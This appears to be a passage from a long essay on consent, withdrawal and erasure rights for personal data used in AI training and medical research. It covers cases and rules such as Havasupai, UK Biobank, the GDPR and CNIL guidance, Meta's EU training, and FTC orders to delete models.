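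Michelle Mello and Leslie Wolf noted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that the consent form in the Havasupai case described a study of the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". That wording is wide enough to cover schizophrenia, so the researchers could say that each donor had agreed. But a study of inbreeding or migration is about the Havasupai as a people, and its findings affect members who never gave blood. Individual consent cannot resolve that problem, however clear the form. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the tribe had its own right to refuse.

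Henrietta Lacks's family had the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2013 researchers in Germany sequenced the genome of HeLa cells and put it online, where it might have revealed disease risks in her living relatives. The researchers took it down after the family complained. That August the family and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, agreed that researchers must apply for access to the full genome data and that a committee including family members would review the applications. The family gained a say over access, but no ownership or money. The agreement binds only researchers funded by the NIH, and anyone with HeLa cells and a sequencing machine can sequence the genome again.

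Salomé Viljoen, a law professor, makes the general version of this argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2021). She argues that companies collect data about one person largely because it helps them predict and influence other people who share that person's features. In one of her examples, people upload photographs of their tattoos, a company trains software on them, and the police use the software to identify somebody else as a gang member. The uploaders may have agreed to everything, but the man the police stop was never in the data and nobody could have asked him. Viljoen calls the ties between people who resemble each other "horizontal" relations and the tie between a user and a company a "vertical" one, and she thinks data law deals almost only with the vertical kind.

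She wants public institutions to decide which uses of data are acceptable, with the affected groups represented, rather than have companies ask more people for consent more often. If one person's data affect many others, that person's consent cannot justify the use, and their refusal may deprive others of a benefit. Her proposal makes her an awkward ally for supporters of individual consent, since a public institution could also decide that people must contribute data they would prefer to withhold.

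The Havasupai had a tribal government that could speak for them, and the Lacks family is small enough to send members to a committee. The people whose posts are used to train a language model have no such representatives, so for now the dispute about training is mostly about individual choice, especially whether a company may treat a person's silence as consent.

### Asking first or letting people object

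An opt-in system lets a company use a person's data only if that person agrees, while an opt-out system lets it use the data unless the person objects. In GDPR terms, opt-in means consent, and opt-out means legitimate interest combined with the right to object.

Research on organ donation shows how much depends on whether people must opt in or opt out. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, a 2003 article in *Science*. In Germany, where people had to sign up as donors, 12 per cent had done so. In Austria, which counted everyone as a donor unless they objected, the figure was 99.98 per cent. Germans and Austrians cannot differ that much in how they feel about organ donation. Most people keep the default, so whoever sets it largely decides the result.

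The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, is cautious about companies scraping data from the web but does not require opt-in in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), a trade press account of the whole document, the board thinks consent will most probably not work, because a scraper has no contact with the people on the pages it copies. The board also rejects the idea that people consent to training by posting in public, or that a site's owner consents by not blocking robots.

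Companies must therefore rely on legitimate interest and pass its three tests. The final version of the EDPB's general guidance, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adds that a company must assess and document all three before it starts using the data, and that a use fails the necessity test if the company could achieve its aim as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people.

The last test, which weighs the company's interest against those of the people concerned, depends largely on what those people could reasonably expect. PPC Land reports two of the board's examples. In one, a platform is open to everyone, does not forbid scraping and warns users that others may scrape their posts, so users can expect scraping. In the other, the platform blocks automated programs and states that nobody may use its users' data for AI, so users cannot expect it. This makes sense as a test of expectations,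 but in both cases the platform made the choice for its users. The board also wants scrapers to stay away from sites that clearly oppose scraping, which again lets the site's owner refuse rather than the user.

People can object only to a use they know about. In its draft, on which consultation closed on 30 October, the EDPB accepts that a developer need not write to each person if that would take disproportionate effort. For example, a notice on the developer's own website is enough for a huge collection of social media and forum posts that goes back twenty years and has no names attached. But a developer that collects the recent discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, must tell each of them. So the people in the largest collections are the least likely to hear in time to object.

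The timing of an objection matters because the board also concedes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) uses this concession against the board's treatment of sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, that a scraper picks up by accident. The board borrows some leniency from a 2019 EU ruling on search engines. The blog argues that a search engine can remove a link about one person on request, but the developer of a trained model can only filter its output. If this is even roughly right, an objection is much more useful before training than after.

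A German court has accepted opt-out for AI training. In 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU from 27 May. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, and on 23 May the court refused. The judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative that intruded less. In weighing the interests, they relied on three facts. Search engines could already find the posts, Meta had removed identifiers such as names and email addresses, and it had told users in advance and let them object or make their posts private. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court examined the case only in summary. It had to decide only whether the GDPR required opt-in, not whether opt-in would be better.

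The privacy campaigners at noyb, who had threatened to sue Meta, think the GDPR requires the company to get people's agreement before using their data for AI. They argued that Meta has so many European users that it would have plenty of data even if only one in ten agreed. A survey of Meta users in Germany that noyb commissioned in 2025 found that only 7 per cent wanted Meta to use their data for AI. A campaign group's survey deserves some caution, but even if the true share were several times higher, an opt-out system would collect data from many people who would refuse if asked.

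Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, defends the opt-out. Meta let people object before training began, without giving reasons. He thinks this goes beyond what the GDPR demands, and that if it is not enough, nobody could lawfully train a model in the EU. He adds that requiring consent would not solve the problem of people changing their minds later, because they can withdraw consent too. He is right about that, but the two systems still differ, because under opt-in the people who might want to leave a model later are those who once agreed to be in it.

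### Private messages and the Irish regulator

Much of the enforcement happens in Dublin, because Google, Meta and other large companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Companies voluntarily bring it their plans, and it tries to change the design before launch. It supervised about 180 AI products and services over the five years, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. By May 2026, AI made up a quarter of the regulator's contact with companies.

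The results of one such round became public on 4 December in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). AI agents are programs that act for a user and may have access to the user's email and messages. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through these agents. The regulator told them that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. Several also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health information, and talks on that continue. For other data, the regulator reminded people that they can opt out.

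The regulator's main reason for the stricter line is that a user who connects an agent to an inbox also exposes everyone who has written to it. Those people probably do not know that the agent exists. Consent from the user would not help them, and consent from all of them would rarely be available. Suppose that a share p of a service's users agree to training, independently of each other. The chance that everyone in a conversation between n people has agreed is

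P = pⁿ

If everyone in a conversation must agree and half of all users do, a company could use a quarter of two-person conversations and about one in a thousand ten-person group chats.

The statement does not name the companies, and promises of this kind are easier to obtain than to check. But they came before the training, when a refusal can still keep data out of the model.

### England's Foresight model

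A health service can contact its patients and ask to use their records, but England's did not do so for the national version of Foresight. This model predicts a patient's next diagnosis or treatment from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London announced it in May 2025. They had trained it on about ten billion events in the records of some 57 million people, nearly everyone in England, inside a secure system that NHS England runs. Patients in England can refuse to let the health service share their confidential records for research, but that refusal does not cover records like these, from which names had been removed.

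Family doctors had supplied their patients' records for research on COVID-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had told it the records were being used to train an AI model. The project did have approval as COVID-19 research, because the researchers were studying how the pandemic had affected people's health. In June 2025 NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer considered the complaint.

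Foresight resembles the Havasupai case more than Moore's. Nobody was hiding a patent, and the researchers kept the records inside the health service's own system. The complaint was that information people had given for one purpose was used for another, under a permission that could arguably cover both. A model of this kind may help most with rare conditions, where each missing patient matters, which is a good reason to build it. It would also have been a good reason to explain the project to the public beforehand.

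Britain has its own version of the GDPR and its own regulator, the Information Commission, which published its expectations of generative AI developers in October 2026. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds these expectations broadly in line with the EDPB's but different on sensitive data, which includes health records.

### Article 88bis

EU governments want to write the opt-out approach into the GDPR itself. Article 88bis of the text they approved on 21 October 2026 names legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f), as a legal ground for developing and operating AI. According to KIberblick's detailed account of the text, the right to object and a duty to take protective measures would apply to AI whatever the legal ground. A company could hold sensitive data in a training set only if they were left there by accident. If it found any, it would have to delete them or, where that is technically impossible,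 keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

Another new article, 25a, could matter as much. If a hospital replaces names with codes and passes the records to a developer that cannot identify the patients, the records would no longer count as personal data for the developer. The patients would then have a GDPR right to object only against the hospital, not the developer.

The governments took some time to reach this position. The European Commission had proposed a similar article, 88c, which included an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The governments rejected it in April 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the decision as final. Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*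 (2026) reported that by 21 May a new compromise text again allowed AI developers to rely on legitimate interest. Industry groups objected that the governments had put this in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law but does not lay down a rule. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in September by the Hungarian technology association IVSZ, warned that national authorities would interpret a recital differently from country to country. Later that month, in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the education unions protested against a leaked draft that turned the recital into Article 88bis. The draft came from the Irish government, which chairs the Council's meetings in the second half of 2026.

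The Council of the EU presents the whole package as a way to simplify the rules on data, privacy and the reporting of security incidents. The argument for this article is legal certainty, since a company that has spent heavily on training wants to know whether it may rely on legitimate interest at all.

Max Schrems, who founded noyb, objects in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that under the proposed article, everything people have typed for decades "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". Noyb points out that the change would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and old chats written when nobody could have foreseen such a use. It regards the safeguards as empty because the right to object already applies without the new article.

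That last criticism is right about training, where companies already rely on legitimate interest and the right to object comes with it. The Council's text also seems weaker here than the Commission's, because it refers back to the ordinary right to object, under which people must give reasons from their own situation. But noyb also says the text would automatically treat a company's interest as overriding. KIberblick reads it differently, and its reading fits the wording better, because the article points to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the duty to weigh the person's interests. The campaigners' fear is more plausible as a prediction about enforcement, since a regulator or judge might find it hard to rule that a company failed the balancing test for an activity the law names with approval.

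None of this is law yet, because the Council cannot negotiate until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February. Two weeks before the Council's vote, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, lists Germany, Austria and Estonia as voting against in the Council, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters. Both may be partly right, since the reported German objections were about trade secrets and cookies, not AI.

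Viljoen's argument applies uncomfortably here, because a parliament is the most obvious institution to decide about data on behalf of everyone, and this one may decide that companies can use people's data without asking them.

### Objections to asking first

A common objection is that consent is a fiction because nobody reads the forms. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* by asking 543 students to join an invented social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Constant requests also tire people, as Europeans know from cookie banners, and the Council's package would reduce the number of banners for that reason.

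This is a strong objection to long consent documents, but it does not favour opt-out. People who never read a form will not read a notice telling them they may object either, and under opt-out the company then takes their data. A short, separate question about training, of the kind Larrauri and her colleagues want for therapy transcripts, avoids most of this problem. But the question is useful only if people can say no without losing the service. Andrews read and understood her form at Northwestern, but she still had no choice.

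The objection that refusals skew the data, which Barbara Evans pressed against data ownership, is harder to answer. Some arithmetic shows when it matters. Let r be the share of people who stay out of a data set, and compare the average of some measurement among those inside with the average among those outside. The error that the missing people cause is

average inside − average of everyone = r × (average inside − average outside)

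Suppose that sepsis develops in 10 per cent of the babies whose parents agree and 15 per cent of the others. If 5 per cent of parents refuse, the data understate the true rate by a quarter of a percentage point. If 80 per cent never reply to a request, the data understate it by four points. The objection is therefore weak against a right to refuse that few people use, but strong against opt-in if most people ignore the request. The bias does less harm than these figures suggest to a model that predicts sepsis from heart rate and temperature, as long as those signs indicate the same risk in both groups. It does more harm if the signs differ in the missing babies, as they may if many of those babies are very premature.

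Using people's data without asking can also skew the data. Andrews reports that after the Havasupai learned how their blood had been used, other Native American groups cut ties with researchers and passed resolutions against taking part in studies. Whole communities were then missing from the data, which is much worse for a model than scattered refusals.

Finally, consent from one person may expose others. A man who publishes his genome also publishes about half of his sister's, and she has no say. Critics of consent are right that it therefore cannot protect privacy. But it would be absurd to give every sibling a veto over a brother's participation in medical research. It is better to require consent where the data mainly concern one person and to apply a general rule where they do not. The Lacks family's committee is a modest example of this approach. The Irish regulator takes a stricter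 position on private messages and does not allow a user to agree on behalf of the people who wrote to them.

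## The view that people may withdraw after training

The Irish regulator obtained its promises about private messages before the companies had trained on them. But many people find out about the training only when the model is already in use, and others agree to it and then change their minds. Supporters of a right to withdraw after training argue that consent means little if people cannot take it back, and that people who were never asked have an even stronger claim to withdraw.

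Withdrawal can mean three things, which cost the developer very different amounts. It can mean that the developer stops putting the person's data into anything new. It can mean that the developer deletes its stored copies, such as the record in a training set. Or it can mean that the developer removes the data from what it has already made, which requires changing the finished model or scrapping it.

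The right to withdraw began with experiments on living bodies. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires that subjects be free to end an experiment they cannot continue. A subject can fully exercise that right by leaving the laboratory. But a blood sample may stay in a freezer after its donor leaves, so research institutions had to decide what withdrawal meant for the sample.

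### Samples that could not move

William Catalona, a urologist at Washington University in St Louis, built up a collection of about 3,500 pieces of prostate tissue and 100,000 samples of blood or serum. More than 30,000 people had enrolled in the studies. In 2003 he took a job at Northwestern University in Chicago and wrote to the participants, asking them to sign a form releasing their samples to him. About 6,000 did. Washington University went to court to establish that it owned the collection.

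Washington University won, and the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the result in *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007). Under Missouri law a gift requires an intention to give, delivery and acceptance. The participants had signed forms that called their samples a "donation", and the university's brochure described giving them as "a free and generous gift". Catalona and eight of his patients argued that the gift was never complete, because participants had kept the right to withdraw. The judges held that a gift can come with a condition, and they read this condition narrowly. Participants could refuse to answer more questions or give more blood. They could also ask the university to stop using their samples, which under the brochure it would then destroy. They could not take the samples back, since federal and state rules treat removed tissue as hazardous waste, or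 choose which laboratory received them next.

The men therefore had a right to prevent new uses of their tissue and, under the brochure, to have it removed from storage. Some consent forms stated that nobody could withdraw results already obtained.

The university had argued for a narrower right to withdraw. According to Scientific American's *Uninformed Consent*, it had removed the identifying details from the samples of people who asked to withdraw, and it contended that federal research rules no longer covered those samples. The trial judge thought that withdrawing meant only that donors could stop providing samples. The appeals court's wording also lets participants stop further research on samples they have already given. Still, an institution can respond to a withdrawal request as the university did, by making the samples untraceable to the donor, and AI developers can do the same with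 personal records.

All the rights in this case came from documents the participants had signed, so the ruling does not help determine what someone who signed nothing can demand.

### What volunteers can take back

US rules for federally funded research give people who withdraw less than most volunteers probably expect. Under 2010 guidance from HHS, the US health department, researchers must stop treating, testing and interviewing the person, and stop gathering private information about them from sources such as medical records. But they may keep the data they already have, including names, and carry out further analyses that fall within the plan the ethics board approved. NIH's *Subject Withdrawal from Research* states that researchers do not need the person's consent to do either.

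Researchers may choose to delete the data if the person asks, but in trials that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, they must keep everything collected before the withdrawal. The department's guidance gives the example of a lung cancer patient who leaves a chemotherapy trial after two months because of the side effects. If the researchers deleted her data, the drug would look safer than it is. This is a very good reason to keep her data, but it rarely applies to training a chatbot, where one person's posts do not correct a dangerous error about anyone else.

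Volunteers in Britain get a clearer choice. In UK Biobank's *Further Information Leaflet* (2009), the charity, which holds samples and health information from 500,000 people, set out three levels of withdrawal:

| Level | Contact with the person | New information from health records | Use of existing samples and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No further contact" | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| "No further access" | Stops | Stops | Continues |
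| "No further use" | Stops | Stops | Stops, and the charity destroys the samples |

Even at the last level, the charity keeps an archive copy of the information for audit. It warns that it may not be able to trace every leftover sample it has sent out, and that it cannot remove anyone from analyses already done. UK Biobank offers the same three levels today. Full withdrawal from Our Future Health, a newer British study, also does not affect research that has already started, according to its page *How can I leave the programme?*

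Few people have used the strongest option. UK Biobank's chief executive told participants in a letter, *Information about the new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, that fewer than 800 of them, or 0.16 per cent, had done so in about ten years (Collins 2018). Losses that small can hardly distort the data. However, these volunteers had all agreed to take part, and people who never agreed might leave in larger numbers.

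UK Biobank has also tightened its control over copies of participants' data. It announced in *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* that, from 1 April 2026, researchers using its online platform would lose access to files that include someone who has withdrawn until they accept the updated versions.

Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, a researcher who trains a model on volunteers' data owns the weights but must send them to the charity, which can pass them on to others. The researcher may not share a model that can reproduce individual volunteers' data. The policy has no rule for weights trained partly on the data of someone who later withdrew. Because the charity classes weights as results, they probably count as an analysis already done and would stay in use.

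In tissue research, the sharpest cut-off for withdrawing consent applies to embryos. Under NIH guidelines, couples who donate an embryo to make stem cells should know that they can withdraw until researchers derive the cells from it, or until nobody holds information linking the embryo to them. After that, the cell line stays in use even though every cell in it descends from their embryo.

AI developers could argue from this that if a couple cannot recall a cell line made entirely of their embryo's cells, one contributor among millions can hardly recall a model. But the couple heard about the cut-off for withdrawal before they gave the embryo, and UK Biobank's volunteers read about theirs in a leaflet. People whose old forum posts were scraped accepted no such terms. The tissue rules are therefore a good reason to hold people to a cut-off only if they knew about it.

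### Erasure and objection under the GDPR

In the European Union, people can ask for their data to be erased even if they never consented to its use. Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lists six grounds for erasure. The first is that the controller no longer needs the data. This could apply to a training set once the model is finished, though a developer planning another model will reply that it still needs the data. Unlawful use is another ground, and in that case regulators may even order the model destroyed. Withdrawn consent and a successful objection are also grounds. The remaining two are narrower and cover data that another law requires the controller to delete and data that a company collected by offering an online service to a child.

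The exceptions to the right to erasure apply only as far as the controller needs to use the data for the excepted purpose. They cover freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, legal claims, and archiving, research or statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A developer whose chatbot answers questions about politicians can probably rely on freedom of information for much of what the model learned about them. The research exception fits a university's sepsis study well and a commercial chatbot less easily.

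Most people in a web-scraped training set would have to rely on the right to object, because developers usually justify using the data by claiming a legitimate interest rather than consent. Article 21 of the same European Union regulation requires objectors to give reasons based on their own situation. A woman hiding from a violent former husband clearly has such reasons, while someone who just dislikes AI may not.

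While the developer checks whether it has compelling grounds to continue using a person's data, the person can demand a restriction, which lets the developer store the data but do almost nothing else with them. This right gets little attention but could matter more than erasure, because someone who objects a month before a training run can use it to keep their data out of the run while the objection is still undecided.

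Under the regulation, as under the research rules, withdrawing consent mostly affects future use of the data. Whatever the controller did with the data beforehand remains lawful. But the duty to erase covers personal data that the controller still holds, so if a model contains someone's data, which is disputed, the duty extends to the model. It is unclear what erasure would then involve. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* points out that the GDPR does not define deletion, which can mean purging the data, making them anonymous or removing them from search results, depending on the case.

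### The French guidance

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, has given more practical detail than the text of the law. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (January 2026) distinguishes requests about training data from requests about the model, and asks developers to tell people which of the two they have dealt with.

A request about training data is fairly ordinary, and the main difficulty is finding the person in the data. A developer need not keep names, or the data set itself, just in case someone makes a request. It may reply that it cannot identify the person, who can then help by supplying a username or a photograph. The regulator would also like there to be lists where people could register an objection before any scraping.

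When a request concerns the model, CNIL first asks whether the model is anonymous, since the rights apply only if it is not. CNIL thinks large language models trained on public sources generally are not, because users can extract information about people from them, especially about public figures. A developer may ask the person for the prompts that bring out their data, and should also have its own test prompts. Some apparent matches will be guesses, or inventions that happen to be right. Others will appear because a chatbot has looked the person up on the web or in an attached database, and in the database case the request should go to whoever runs it.

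If the model contains the person's data, the developer must weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm their disclosure could do against the cost and feasibility of removing them. CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase their data from it. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive and the model properly informs users about what public figures do. In the second, an insurance model trained on real claims reveals the financial settlement of one customer's claim when users ask certain questions. The developer must in principle offer that customer a solution, even though the customer had not objected to being in the training data.

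The regulator considers retraining the model without the person's data the most effective solution. Developers may handle many requests in one retraining. They have one month to respond, or three if the requests are complex or numerous. If they cannot retrain in that time, they can filter the model's output until the next training. After retraining, they should move their customers to the new version, by contract if necessary.

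CNIL prefers general filters, which remove personal details about anyone, to a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot answers questions about every doctor in a town except one, its users can guess that this doctor is on the list.

Weighing the cost of retraining makes the right weakest against the largest models, which are the most expensive to retrain and often have the most users. Retraining also requires the original data, so a developer that deleted them early, as privacy law usually encourages, can offer only filters. The regulator warns that a request developers can refuse today may succeed later, as techniques improve. That is sensible, but the person has to notice the improvement and ask again.

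### China and the European Health Data Space

Under Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, an organisation must delete personal information in listed cases, including when the person withdraws consent. If deletion is technically difficult, the organisation must stop all processing except storing the information and keeping it secure.

For an ordinary database this is a sensible compromise, close to the GDPR's restriction of processing. It could be far harsher for a model, because if the weights contain someone's information and the developer cannot remove it, a literal reading would let the developer store the model but not run it. However, the article does not mention models, and a developer could argue that responding to other people does not use that person's information. A law that shut down a national chatbot over one request would be surprising,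 so the milder reading is much more likely to prevail.

The European Health Data Space is an EU system through which researchers and companies will be able to apply for patients' records, including for training AI. People's records will be included unless they opt out. *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) advises the national offices that will run the system. The guideline is not binding, but the right it describes is in the EU regulation. Anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their mind later. Unlike under the GDPR, patients do not have to base their choice on their particular situation, and companies cannot override it by claiming compelling grounds.

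This opt-out also rules out the tactic Washington University tried. According to Inside Privacy's *Five Key Take-Aways on Secondary Use of Health Data*, once people opt out, nobody may pass on data identifiable as theirs in a data set, even in anonymous form. Governments can make exceptions only for certain uses by public bodies, under strict conditions. The European Commission had proposed the system without an opt-out, but the European Parliament and some governments insisted on adding one.

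But the opt-out has gaps. Misek and colleagues note that it applies only to records in the country that provided the care, so a German who broke a leg in Austria may have to opt out twice. Under Article 71 of the regulation, it also does not affect uses that an office permitted before the person opted out. The European Union will apply the rules on this kind of use from 26 March 2029.

### Is staying out of the next model enough?

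AI companies' promises to their users closely follow the research rules. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats of users who allowed it. It told them that if they later switched the setting off, it would stop using their stored chats in future training, but the data would stay in models it had already trained and in training already under way. In 2025, OpenAI's promise to ChatGPT users who opted out covered new conversations. People who never had an account can ask OpenAI to filter their personal data out of ChatGPT's answers. According to Leiden Law Blog, AI companies in general seem to have settled on filtering.

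In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, defends privacy teams that delete a person's data wherever the company stores it and exclude the person from every future training run, but leave existing models as they are. Kota argues that a company can guarantee the exclusion and let an auditor check it, whereas methods for removing a record's influence from a trained model are not yet reliable enough for a company to prove to a regulator that they worked. Kota adds that retraining would barely improve the person's privacy, because one record's influence is spread so thinly over billions of weights.

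Kota limits the argument to cases where the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model does not reproduce memorised data. If any of these conditions fails, a planned retraining becomes an option again. Kota also concedes that no regulator has yet tested the position in an enforcement case.

The claim about thin influence is right on average but can fail for unusual people, as a very simple model shows. Suppose that the model predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital by averaging the stays of similar patients. Removing one patient, who stayed x days, from a group of n patients whose average stay is m lowers the average by

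(x − m) / (n − 1)

If Ana stayed in hospital for 45 days and a model predicts length of stay by averaging 10,000 patients who stayed 5 days on average, removing her record lowers its prediction by 0.004 days, or about six minutes. But if the model groups patients by diagnosis, and only three others had her rare disease and stayed 5 days each, removing her record lowers the prediction for that disease from 15 days to 5. The effect depends on how many people the model treats as similar to her, not on the size of the whole training set. A company that argues that removing one person's record makes little difference should therefore test its model on people with rare features as well as typical ones.

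Critics of removing data only from future models reply that the harm continues while the old model is in use. Leiden Law Blog mentions ChatGPT falsely describing someone as a murderer. Leaving that person's data out of next year's model would do little to help them now, and it might not help later either, because a model can invent a crime for someone it learned almost nothing about. Filtering the current model's output would help more and sooner.

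Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* describes a harm that is harder to filter. Once a model has learned from people's genomes, it can keep predicting health risks for those people and their relatives without any stored sequence, perhaps after the people have died. But much of this ability comes from other people's data. If one brother withdraws and the other stays, the model can still learn a good deal about the brother who left, so retraining without his data would remove his contribution but leave most of the risk.

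Some people object to taking part in a model even though they do not fear exposure. For example, a pacifist may learn that an army uses a model trained on her essays. Filtering the model's output would not resolve her complaint. One could answer that research volunteers cannot recall published papers either, but a paper reports a finding once, while a company may sell a model for years. Her complaint seems fair, but it is a weak reason to retrain the model for everyone if her essays made no detectable difference to it. The case for retraining is stronger if thousands of people withdraw together, or if the person is an artist whose style users request by name.

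Excluding people's data from future training runs is therefore a reasonable response to most withdrawals if the old model does not stay in use for long. A developer that sells access could make this response much better by announcing when it will retire each model, so that people who withdraw know when their data will be out of use.

### One objection and two models

Suppose a developer trains model A on medical records, including Ana's, in January 2030 and releases it on 1 March. Ana asks to withdraw on 1 June, and the developer starts training model B on 1 October. The example is set in 2030 because the health data opt-out will apply by then, and it assumes the other rules stay the same. What Ana can demand depends on how her data reached the developer.

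| Rule | Model A, released 1 March | Model B, in training from 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| US research rules | Stays as it is | May use data collected before 1 June if the approved study plan covers it |
| UK Biobank, "no further use" | Probably stays as it is | Must leave her out |
| GDPR, following CNIL | If it contains her data, the developer must respond by 1 July, or 1 September in complex cases, with a filter if it cannot retrain in time | Must leave her out if her objection succeeds, and while the developer is still checking |
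| Chinese law | Delete her information or, if that is technically difficult, only store and secure it | Must leave her out |
| European Health Data Space | Stays as it is | Must leave her out, unless the permit dates from before 1 June |
| Anthropic's 2025 terms, if the data were chats | Stays as it is | Leaves her out, because training had not begun |

Most of the differences in the right-hand column come from timing. If Ana had written on 2 October, Anthropic's terms would have left her data in both models. Under the health data rules, the outcome depends on the date of the permit, so a company with one broad permit from 2029 could keep training on her record after she opted out. Under the GDPR, she could still object in October, but by then the developer could cite the cost of starting again, and she might get only a filter on model B as well.

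The developer might also have published model A's weights in March. It could then put a filter on its own service, but not on the copies other people run. CNIL asks developers to encourage recipients of an earlier version to delete it or switch to the latest one, but recipients who prefer the old version may ignore the request.

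## Orders to destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained data

When one person asks to be removed from a model, the developer can often add a filter and keep the model running. A developer that broke the law to get its training data may face a stronger remedy, and in a few cases regulators have ordered companies to destroy the model along with the data. Lawyers call this model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement, after the rule that wrongdoers must hand over what they gained. Some collections of human tissue have also been destroyed, and the parents' lawsuit in Texas shows what can be lost when that happens.

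### Texas burns its blood samples

Texas screens newborns for disease by pricking their heels and drying drops of blood on paper cards. Parents sued over cards that the state's health department had kept for research since 2002. Fox News' *Texas health authorities to destroy baby blood taken without consent* reported that the parents feared someone would misuse their children's health data. In December 2009 the department agreed to destroy every sample taken before 27 May of that year. It said it was settling to protect the screening programme, according to the Texas Tribune's *DSHS Will Destroy Blood Spots* (2009).

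Yet the parents who had sued did not insist on destruction. The Texas Tribune's *DNA Destruction* (2010) describes a late plan to keep the samples in a research database while asking parents for consent electronically. The plaintiffs were willing to give up their settlement for this plan, but the department was not. The newspaper then discovered that the department had given hundreds of samples to a US armed forces laboratory between 2003 and 2007, for a DNA database, and had not been open about it with legislators or the public. The plaintiffs no longer trusted the department to store the samples, so they withdrew their offer. In March 2010 the state sent more than five million samples to an incinerator near Houston.

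Researchers lost a great deal. Richard Finnell of Texas A&M wrote that the settlement took the state "back to square one", as Akst reported in *Consent issues nix blood samples*. According to an article summarised in Baylor College of Medicine's *Better policies on use of newborn blood spots can enhance research*, the samples could have helped doctors diagnose and treat genetic diseases. Burning the samples also did not affect those that had already left the state's possession. Courthouse News reported a later lawsuit alleging that the state had distributed, sold or traded at least 8,800 of them. Similarly, Minnesota destroyed about 1.1 million cards in 2014 after settling with 21 families, according to MPR News' *After settlement, Minn. to destroy 1.1M newborn blood samples* (2014).

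### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, including a ban on deceiving customers about their data. Until 2019 it dealt with misused data mainly through fines, deletion of the data and promises of better behaviour. That year it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without parental consent. One commissioner, Rohit Chopra, dissented, partly because Google could keep an algorithm that the data had improved.

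The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected data from Facebook users after telling them it would not collect identifying information, and had trained algorithms on the data to target advertisements. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article, traces how the agency reused this wording in later cases.

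| Company | Year of order | What the FTC alleged | What had to go, besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceived Facebook users to collect their data | Algorithms derived even partly from the data |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition, and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Models developed even partly with the data |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Unlawfully collected children's data through its weight-loss app, Kurbo | As for Everalbum |
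| Ring | 2023 | Mishandled customers' home video recordings | Models developed from staff review of the recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo | 2023 | Unlawfully collected schoolchildren's data | As for Everalbum |
| Rite Aid | 2024 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as criminals | Models derived even partly from shoppers' images |
| Avast | 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising to block tracking | Models and software based on the data |
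| X-Mode, Gravy Analytics, Mobilewalla | 2024–2025 | Sold sensitive location data | Models developed even partly with the data |

The agency did not always order companies to destroy their models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices to train speech recognition, and of misleading parents about deletion. The order barred Amazon from using recordings it should have deleted to build or improve models in future, but let it keep its existing models. This is close to what AI companies now promise users who opt out.

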